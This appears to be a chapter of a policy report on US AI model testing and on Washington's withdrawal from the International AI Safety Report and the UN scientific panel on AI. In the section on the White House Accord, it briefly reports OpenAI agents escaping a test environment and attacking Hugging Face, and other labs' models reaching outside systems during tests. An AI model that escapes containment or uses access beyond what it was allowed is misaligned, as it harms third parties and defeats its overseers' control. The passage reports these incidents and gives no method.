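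The 2026 evaluation covers only capability and cost, which makes it a better candidate for a shared baseline. It would be an even better candidate if China published comparable tests of American models and each side could inspect the other's methods. Testing practice has come up in the two governments' direct talks, but CAISI's published evaluations are entirely American work.

### The network's new name

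The international network of testing institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name.

The network's members still work together on how to test AI. NIST reports that the network has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. NIST also lists joint work by CAISI and the British institute. The United States has therefore kept cooperating with allies, even though it dropped this from CAISI's list of tasks.

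Agreed practices within the network would help one government understand another's tests, but they would not oblige members to publish their results or accept anyone else's. China was not among the network's founders, so even if the members agreed on a method, the United States and China would still not share one.

### Testing models before release

The largest growth in American assessment was domestic and came in 2026. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before public release. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed research and testing agreements in August 2024, under Biden, and that CAISI had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

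By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or removed safeguards, which lets it test for dangerous knowledge that a model might otherwise refuse to reveal. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Few outside bodies have this access, so CAISI's private findings may be better evidence about American models than its published comparisons are about Chinese ones.

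The president extended this work on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, but put different agencies in charge. The order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST, CAISI's parent, is only consulted. The process does not cover biological or chemical dangers, which remain on CAISI's list.

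The order also called for a voluntary framework with three parts:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
- They can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

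The period is at most 30 days and ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The order also states that nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

"Voluntary" soon became a less accurate description, because companies that volunteered for review now knew the government had other ways to keep a model off the market. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose worldwide suspension overshadowed the Évian summit. Coleman (2026) writes in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that Amazon had reportedly shown officials how a user could get around the safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after Anthropic strengthened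 its filters and agreed to work with officials on security, but only some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request before releasing them publicly on 9 July.

Officials briefed the large AI companies on the finished framework on 4 August but did not publish it. The framework at first exempted open-weight models like DeepSeek's, which CAISI can test only after release in any case. The Center for AI Safety says the White House was soon planning to include open-weight models once they reached the frontier.

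### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also reached outside systems during tests. These incidents documented a danger that was hard to call demonstrable when Lutnick wrote CAISI's mandate, though they were containment failures that fell well short of a permanent loss of control.

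The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, addresses this danger directly. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the companies agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models:

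1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. Alignment roughly means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should prevent models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor makes its own assessment of the controls.
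4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three.

The Accord is broader than the June order, which concerns only cyber capabilities, and it is an official American text that addresses a form of loss of control. But the companies do the assessing, not the government. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

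It originally had no dates either. On 3 December the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and they agreed on some deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it has judged whether its controls work.

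### Who can see the results

Foreign governments can read CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, along with the network's list of testing practices. They can see much less about American models. NIST's May announcement gives the number of CAISI's evaluations under the company agreements but none of the scores. The June order allows agencies to share their classified assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but makes no provision for sharing them with other governments. Allies may learn some results through intelligence channels, but the public and China would not be able to examine them. Under the Accord, auditors report to the company's board.

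Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model finds unknown software flaws could help attackers, and developers need to protect unreleased products. There is less reason to hide the rules of the process, and people with quite different politics have objected to doing so. Senate Democrats asked for a public framework in August, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the existing one. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump in September to release the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that month that it was still unpublished.

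CAISI has since also become less open. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems, and it had not resumed by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. By then it had no permanent director and a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its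 British counterpart gets.

The interruption matters more abroad than in Washington, because officials with access there can still learn what the tests found. The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at Évian would give allies access to models but not to the American test results, and it is unlikely to extend to China.

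## Which international AI assessments did the United States stop backing, and on what grounds?

As the United States expanded its own AI testing, it distanced itself from two international assessments of AI. The second International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 without American support. Nine days later, the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN scientific panel on AI.

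The administration publicly defended its UN vote, but it appears never to have explained its absence from the Report. Each government fills its own seat on the Report's advisory panel, so the United States could leave its seat empty. The UN's experts, however, serve as individuals, and two of them are American despite the vote.

### The missing American nominee

The advisory panel for the first edition of the Report had nominees from 30 countries (Bengio, January 2025). The panel for the second edition had nominees from 29 of those countries, including China, but not from the United States (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The European Union, the OECD and the UN were represented on both panels.

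A casual reader could miss the change, because the second edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that passes 30 only if it includes the three organisations. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a short notice on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), gives the number of nations as 29.

The Trump administration kept the seat at first. By 4 July 2025, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce who worked on AI and technology, had replaced Biden's nominee, Saif Khan, on the UK government's list of panel members. The administration had been in office for more than five months by then, so it probably chose Warren itself.

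When the United States withdrew is less clear. The Report's team published two interim updates in late 2025 because AI was changing too fast for an annual review. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the October update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still counted 30 countries, as did the November update (Bengio and colleagues, 2025). That is weak evidence that the United States was still on the panel, since the team may have copied the number from older text. But when the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed to a reporter that the United States had declined to back it, and said that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions before declining to sign the final one, which fits the count in the updates.

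American officials therefore seem to have taken part in much of the drafting and left near the end, although the list of countries alone might suggest that the United States was absent from the start.

### What backing the Report involves

A government that backs the Report takes on very little, although Bengio's word "sign" may suggest something like a treaty. It nominates someone to comment on drafts, has its name printed, and is asked to promote the findings at home.

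The press release for the second edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes the Report as "backed by" the advisory panel. But in the Report, Bengio and colleagues write that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the Report endorses any particular policy. The first edition's list of panel members had no such statement. It first appeared in the October 2025 update, when the team still counted 30 countries. If anything, then, the role the United States declined in 2026 was slightly smaller than the one it had taken in 2025.

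For the same reason, the absence of the United States from the list does not show that Washington rejects any particular finding.

The administration's nominee could have recorded a dissent, as Ireland's did in 2024. Other governments would then have known which finding the administration disputed, and the scientists could have answered it. Because the administration left the list instead, outsiders cannot tell whether it objected to a finding, to the whole exercise, or only to having its name on an international document about AI safety.

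### The reason nobody gave

The United States appears to have given no official explanation. The Department of Commerce, whose official had held the seat, did not respond to a request for comment at the time. The timing allows at least two interpretations. Officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may have been following a broader policy of leaving international arrangements. The United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

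The scope of the second edition makes an objection to its content somewhat less likely. The first edition had separate sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. The second omits these subjects and covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. An administration that disliked the Paris statement's language on sustainability would have found less to object to in the second edition. It still covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, all of which Lutnick had put on CAISI's list of tasks.

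However, the second edition kept its section on loss of control and added one on risks to human autonomy. One of its three main chapters covers risk management, including the practices of AI companies. The edition recommends no specific policies, but officials who thought early regulation was a greater danger than AI might still not have wanted their country's name associated with that chapter.

The Report's link with the UN may be another reason the United States stopped backing it. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the Report partly to complement other work, including the UN scientific panel's. Bengio chairs the Report and later became co-chair of the UN panel. Officials who opposed the panel could have seen the two as parts of one project, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

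There is also no public sign of whether the United States will nominate anyone for the next edition. It could return easily, because the seats are meant for the 30 countries that Britain invited to Bletchley. Australia and the Philippines had no nominee in July 2025, but both were back on the list by February 2026.

### The Americans who stayed

American scientists stayed involved after the US government left. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers for the second edition, nine of whom worked at American universities, including Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and MIT. Two of the nine, Nestor Maslej of Stanford and Conor McGlynn of Harvard, were among the four core writers.

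At least eight of the 24 senior advisers also worked at American universities or research institutes. They included the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Alondra Nelson, who for part of Biden's term led the White House science office that Kratsios now directs.

The leading American developers also reviewed the second edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had reviewed the first, and OpenAI joined them for the second. Reviewing a draft does not mean agreeing with it, but these companies evidently thought the Report worth their time when their government had stopped supporting it, or was at least deciding whether to continue.

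The pattern was nearly the reverse for China. It kept its government seat, and the Tsinghua professors Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang remained senior advisers. But Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese developer among the first edition's reviewers, does not appear in the second, and no other Chinese developer replaced it. That gap matters as much as the American one to anyone worried about how well the Report reflects work inside Chinese laboratories.

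Without the US government, the Report probably lacked some expertise that universities and companies could not supply. CAISI had tested unreleased models from several developers, so its staff could compare them as no single company could. A nominee from the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent, could not have disclosed secret results, but might have warned the writers if a draft was misleading. Some contact is likely to continue because CAISI still works with the British institute that hosts the Report's secretariat.

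### What the UN scientific panel can do

The UN scientific panel has a similar job to the Report but a different relationship with governments. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, its main task is to write an annual report that synthesises and analyses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It also writes shorter thematic briefs and presents its findings to the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations.

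These tasks give the panel no power over governments or companies, so it cannot inspect laboratories, demand models for testing or set binding standards.

The UN scientific panel covers a much wider subject than the second International AI Safety Report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven fields in the panel's first report, published on 1 July 2026, including the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, and child safety. Washington had resisted international language on several of these subjects elsewhere, and the International AI Safety Report had just dropped some of them.

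Selecting the panel's members took about five months. Secretary-General António Guterres opened a call for nominations after the Assembly created the panel, and more than 2,600 people became candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN's telecommunications agency, UNESCO and the UN office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates, as Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports. Guterres announced a list of 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly then had to approve it.

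The members serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, counts two from the United States and two from China. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Vipin Kumar as one of the Americans. Some members from other countries work for American companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Joëlle Barral of France leads research at Google DeepMind.

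Governments have more influence over who sits on the UN panel than over who writes the Report, because the General Assembly approves the list of panel members. Once the members are appointed, governments have less influence, because none has a seat of its own to fill or leave empty. Scientists from a country that voted against the panel, as the United States did, can still help write its assessment.

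### How the United States came to vote against it

The Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. It adopted the resolution by consensus, meaning no country asked for a vote. The United States had already let the idea pass under Biden, when it accepted the Global Digital Compact, and it did so again seven months into Trump's second term.

Letting a text pass by consensus does not necessarily mean supporting it, since delegations often decide that a fight is not worth the trouble. But the US delegation was willing to oppose another text alone that same morning, which it did not do over the AI panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the US delegate demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States,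 a group of former Soviet republics. The United States then cast the only vote against it, with 114 countries in favour and 19 abstaining.

On 24 September, both assessments came up at a Security Council debate on AI chaired by South Korea. Guterres urged all member states to nominate experts for the panel, according to the UN transcript. Bengio briefed the Council on the International AI Safety Report, and David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, described it as part of his country's work on AI.

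Speaking for the United States in the same debate, Kratsios said the country totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. He added that "bureaucratic management" would not lead to a flourishing future with AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

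Like most of Vance's speech in Paris, Kratsios's remarks are about governance, not assessment. But Guterres had expressed the kind of view Kratsios opposed. In his speech to the Council, Guterres had asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and had described the panel and the Global Dialogue as tools for making AI safer and more accountable. A listener could reasonably have concluded that the UN's leadership wanted the panel's science to lead to rules.

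The UN launched the Global Dialogue the next day (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). Axios (2025) wrote that if AI causes disasters in the future, the American position may leave the United States outside any global agreement on how to deal with them.

Kratsios repeated the position in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, eight days after the vote on the panel. He said the administration had stated its rejection of global governance "many times", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

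### What the Assembly voted on in February

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked the Assembly for a recorded vote on the 40 names Guterres had recommended. The list received 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not take part, which is common at the UN and is weak evidence of their views.

The panel had existed on paper since August, as the United Nations information centre in Washington makes clear, and in this vote the Assembly appointed its members. Many news reports wrongly say that the vote created the panel. Yeni Şafak's headline was *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* (2026). The Associated Press's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) appeared with a summary line saying the two countries voted against the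 panel's "establishment".

The US administration let the Assembly create the panel without a vote, and objected on the record only when the time came to appoint its members. Dating the panel's creation to February wrongly suggests that the United States opposed it from the start. The mistake is understandable, because the US delegate also spoke of objecting to the panel's establishment.

The United States was still willing to take part in other UN appointments. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the UN system, and nobody asked for a vote.

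### The American objections and the panel's mandate

The US delegate made four related objections, all recorded in the official press record. The table sets each beside the relevant part of the panel's mandate and includes the Global Dialogue, which the delegate also opposed. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice.

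| What the US delegate said | What the mandate provides |
|---|---|
| "With sovereignty in mind", the United States strongly objects to the panel "as currently constituted" | The panel's reports bind no government, and its members serve as individuals |
| The panel and the Dialogue are a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" | The panel synthesises existing research; the Dialogue is a place for discussion |
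| The UN should focus on its "core missions": peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid | The panel assesses AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military field |
| The UN should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition | The panel has no power to regulate |

The last objection applies least to the panel, which summarises research and cannot regulate anything. The panel has since been careful not to look as if it wants to regulate. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the first report because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work on evidence. The US delegate could not have known about that decision in February, but the panel's mandate was already six months old.

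The charge of overreach is also hard to defend legally. Under Article 13 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly is responsible for initiating studies to promote cooperation in economic, social and other fields, and a scientific review of AI seems to fall well within that. "Competence" can also mean ability, and it is fair to ask whether the UN has enough technical knowledge to assess frontier models. The answer depends mostly on the 40 members and the evidence they can get. The press record contains no American criticism of any member's qualifications.

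In August the US delegate had made almost the same argument about core missions on a subject unrelated to AI, saying that the text on the Commonwealth of Independent States diverted attention from the UN's main task of keeping the peace. This suggests that the objection to the panel came at least partly from a general view of what the UN is for.

One of the four grounds is sovereignty, although the panel takes no decision away from Washington. But the resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue, and one stated aim of the Dialogue is to strengthen global AI governance. If the panel's findings become the accepted starting point there, a government that rejects new international rules may have to dispute the science as well as argue with diplomats, which would be harder than weakening the panel's standing at the outset.

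That is an understandable reason to oppose the panel, but it doesn't bear on whether the panel's findings will be accurate. The United States could have accepted the assessment and opposed the rules later, as the Bletchley Declaration allowed.

The phrase "as currently constituted" seems to leave room for a different panel that the United States could accept. The objection might have been to the breadth of the mandate, the way Guterres chose the members or the link with the Global Dialogue. The delegate did not say what would have to change, so the panel's supporters did not know what concession to offer.

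### How the panel's supporters replied

Uruguay's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter. The bloc wants international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. In its prepared statement, the Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the list of names and said it had always asked for a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection.

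Guterres in effect answered the concern about sovereignty when he said the panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, Newsday reported. The United States has CAISI, its intelligence agencies and most of the leading developers, so it can form its own view of the risks. A country with none of these has to rely on what American and Chinese companies or governments tell it. An independent assessment makes it easier for such a country to decide for itself.

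Some of the replies probably confirmed American suspicions. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations that created the panel. Speaking for both countries, Spain's delegate said that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself" and quoted his prime minister as saying that AI "may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable". He defended the scientific panel by pointing to the governance that might follow from it, which is the connection the United States objected to.

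China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue". The delegate also wanted the panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran made a similar request. Governments often make such requests of advisory bodies, and there is nothing improper in them, but they show that the United States was not alone in seeing political stakes in the panel's work.

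America's allies supported the panel. Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, and called on the members to protect the panel's scientific excellence and independence. Mexico's delegate praised the balance of disciplines and regions and regretted that the vote was on the list as a whole.

Britain gave the most useful reply on trust. Its delegate said that people would widely use the panel's reports only if they trusted the panel's independence and rigour. He asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The United States could have made the same request, which would have directly addressed the fear that politics might distort the findings and given Washington a standard by which to judge them later.

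### Why Ukraine abstained

Ukraine abstained for a separate reason. Its delegate said that Ukraine supported establishing the panel, and it had also joined the statement that Cyprus read out. But it had "serious reservations" about one expert on the list, whom Russia had nominated. According to the delegate, this expert had close links with Russian state institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

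The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one and accept the rest. Abstaining let it register its objection without joining the United States in opposing the panel.

Ukraine's complaint is also more specific than anything the US delegate said. It concerns one member's independence, and the panel could respond, for example, by disclosing members' interests or keeping members off subjects where they have a conflict of interest. The UN's press record includes no reason for Tunisia's abstention or Paraguay's vote against.

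### The United States in Geneva

The United States took part in the Global Dialogue's first full session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, although its delegate had called the Dialogue an overreach five months earlier. It may have attended to argue for a narrower agenda or to avoid leaving the discussion to others, so its attendance does not necessarily mean that it had changed its position.

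The United States kept its presence modest, participating "at the working level", as Tanner and colleagues describe it. Its speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. Several heads of state attended, and Guterres opened the session. The European Union also sent an official, but a more senior one, Roberto Viola, who runs the European Commission's department for digital technology. In the EU's statement, he stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

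According to Richardson (2026), *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, an account by someone who attended, Strickland argued in her speech that AI is creating a new industry with large benefits if people adopt it widely and responsibly. She said that governments help to establish public trust by using AI themselves, and that they should treat industry as a full partner. She also argued that countries should involve companies in shaping standards, because companies often understand the scope of AI development better than governments do. Tanner and colleagues add that she spoke of deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty.

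The point about companies implies that the best evidence about AI is in private hands. Few people would dispute that developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, but developers also have a commercial interest in how the public sees the risks. Their private knowledge is therefore a reason to want an independent assessment. Neither account mentions Strickland commenting on the panel's report, which Bengio and Ressa presented at the same meeting, or repeating the February objections.

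Her emphasis was less unusual among governments than the February vote might suggest. More than 1,500 written submissions came in during six months of preparation. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many of the states that had outvoted the United States over the panel also cared more about gaining access to AI than restraining it, although they wanted help from the UN and Washington preferred to offer help from American industry.

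The Dialogue's next session will be in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue is mandated to meet only that one more time, whereas the panel's members have three-year terms. The United States will therefore have an early chance to oppose extending the Dialogue. The panel's next annual report is due to inform the same meeting, and its members, including the two Americans, can keep working until February 2029.

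## Why did Washington turn away from international assessment?

The Trump administration gave reasons for opposing the UN scientific panel but none for dropping its support for the International AI Safety Report, so outsiders have to infer its motives from speeches, documents and the timing of decisions. Five common explanations are a defence of national sovereignty, fear of Chinese influence, worry that talk of safety leads to costly rules, a general retreat from international organisations, and disbelief in the risks. An official can hold several of these views at once, but each would lead the United States to avoid different assessments, and the record since 2025 fits some explanations much better than others.

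### National sovereignty

Supporters of the sovereignty argument believe Americans should live only under rules their own elected government makes. When Kratsios addressed the Security Council in September 2025, the United States argued that the UN is the wrong venue for managing AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving commentary, took the speech to mean that the UN would never dictate American AI policy.

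Neither the panel nor the Report can dictate anything, so the argument against them needs a further reason. Gennarini (2026) offered one in testimony to Congress about the UN in general, arguing that the UN does badly at its core work on peace and security but is very effective at promoting controversial social policies, where it has no competence. The UN Charter describes cooperation between states, but Gennarini said that UN agreements increasingly describe a system of "global governance". Anyone who accepts this has reason to resist even a non-binding body, because it can still spread norms.

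If sovereignty were the main motive, the United States would oppose UN bodies but object much less to scientific work done outside the UN. Its vote against the UN panel fits this explanation well, but the lack of a US nominee for the Report does not, because the Report is not a UN product and governments do not approve its text.

Trump's first term is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. According to CSIS, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments, in 2020. Trump presumably cared about sovereignty then too, so something else must have changed.

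### Chinese influence

One policy in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The plan criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

Chinese influence in an international body could be a problem for Washington even if China did not control it. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, argues that China's work in the UN and its agencies lets it set agendas and norms that may challenge Western interests. China has also been open about its preference for the UN. According to CSIS, China's AI governance plan, published three days after the American one, treats the UN as the main forum for governing AI.

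This explanation predicts that the United States would stay in groups without China and be wary of groups with it. The United States did stay in the network of testing institutes, whose founders did not include China. But it also signed the Delhi declaration and the Carolina Principles alongside China, and none of its delegate's objections to the UN panel in February 2026 mentioned China.

Fear of Chinese influence is also a reason for the United States to stay and compete. CSIS argues that the American withdrawal adds to a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill. The withdrawal left the Report's advisory panel with a Chinese nominee and no American one. Officials probably do fear Chinese influence, but that fear doesn't explain why they chose to leave.

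### Safety talk as a route to rules

In his Paris speech, Vance expressed the fear that early rules would make America lose its lead. Kratsios (2026) made a fuller case a year later in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he warned that countries could leave AI's potential unrealised for decades, as they did with nuclear power. He said that too many international forums, including the Global Dialogue, maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", and that obsessions with risk become excuses for centralised management. According to the Daily Tribune (2026), he added that centralisation in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.

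Like Vance's argument, this one can hold even if the evidence of risk is right. An official who accepted it would object to public, international work on safety but not to private testing under American control. The United States roughly followed this pattern, as it kept measuring cyber and biological dangers at home but avoided texts that linked them to new institutions.

The administration also disliked the word "safety". According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, in March 2025 NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partner scientists, and told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

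Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, attributes part of this dislike to culture. Some Republicans think "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and the Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk. Kraus suggests that officials may therefore distrust any international discussion of AI risk, even one that barely touches these subjects. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the edition of the Report that the administration declined to back had already dropped bias and the environment as topics.

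The administration ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back another, so delay was not its only fear. David Sacks, an investor who had helped design Trump's AI policy, saw that these actions were inconsistent with it. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he wrote that the president had been right to favour innovation and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril". The administration evidently accepts some restraints on American companies when it chooses them itself.

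### The January 2026 withdrawals

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. The order followed a review he had requested in February 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that many such organisations served a "globalist project" and sought to constrain American sovereignty, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Rubio defends Trump withdrawal from 66 international orgs* reports that Rubio denied America was turning its back on the world and said it was rejecting "an outdated model of multilateralism".

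The American position may be part of a general retreat from the UN, with Washington seeing AI as one more subject on which the organization had overstepped. A list of the American mission's positions at the UN, compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, offers some support for this. It includes opposition to global AI governance along with objections on torture, prisons and the use of force.

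*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the full list of bodies, which also supports the explanation. The list includes two that assess science for governments, the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity. It also includes the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. The administration takes cyberattacks seriously, so Trump was evidently willing to leave an international forum on a danger he did not dispute.

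But the list contains no body devoted to AI. The UN had already formally created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but Trump named neither. He also left out the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency that helped review candidates for the panel) and the network of testing institutes, though he did include informal groups such as the Freedom Online Coalition. Trump said his review was continuing, so these omissions may not be final. Even so, they suggest that officials chose which bodies to leave, and a general dislike of international organisations would not explain that choice.

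The Report's second edition came out without an American nominee four weeks after the order, and the timing suggests a possible connection. Officials may have applied the review's reasoning to the Report even though it was not on the list, but no public document shows that they did.

### Disbelief in the risks

The strongest evidence that Trump disbelieved in existential risk from AI is his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that those warning AI would "kill us all" were the same people who had warned about global warming (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked companies to improve their models more slowly. Trump responded that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president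 with a high IQ.

Kratsios had said something similar a year before, when he told the Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS. His remark is better evidence about the decisions on the Report and the panel, because Trump's speech came more than seven months after both.

American testing of AI models before their release grew in 2026, which a government that did not believe in the risks would have little reason to do. Trump's UN speech was also less dismissive than its best-known lines. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) quotes him as saying of AI that "we have to be careful", and *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. A week after the speech, he signed an accord under which companies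 are to check for unintended break-ins by their own models.

A narrower version of this explanation fits better. Officials may accept that AI helps hackers or weapons makers but doubt that humans could lose control of it. This would explain why Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI specified "demonstrable" risks, and why the June 2026 order on testing covered only cyber capabilities. It could also explain some unease about the Report, which discusses loss of control at length. But a government can record its disagreement with part of the Report, so doubt about loss of control was not a sufficient reason to leave.

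### Helberg's remarks in June

On 1 June 2026, Under Secretary Helberg said at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", Nextgov reported. But he also saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and spoke of working with partners on "the identification of real-world harms".

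Helberg was open to some joint assessment with chosen partners, since identifying harms is a form of assessment. His examples did not include loss of control, which fits the narrower form of disbelief. He named "governance" as the thing to avoid, which fits the arguments about sovereignty and rules.

Helberg said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. The opportunity statement he promoted at the Pax Silica summit later that month did not create a joint assessment. His remarks are therefore better evidence of what officials were considering than of what they adopted.

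### Divisions among Trump's advisers

Trump's advisers disagreed about AI through most of 2026, although all five explanations treat Washington as a single decision-maker. Anthropic's Mythos model triggered the disagreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system from such models, according to E&E News. In May, technology investors persuaded Trump to shelve an order on AI, Fortune (2026) reported, but he signed one in June.

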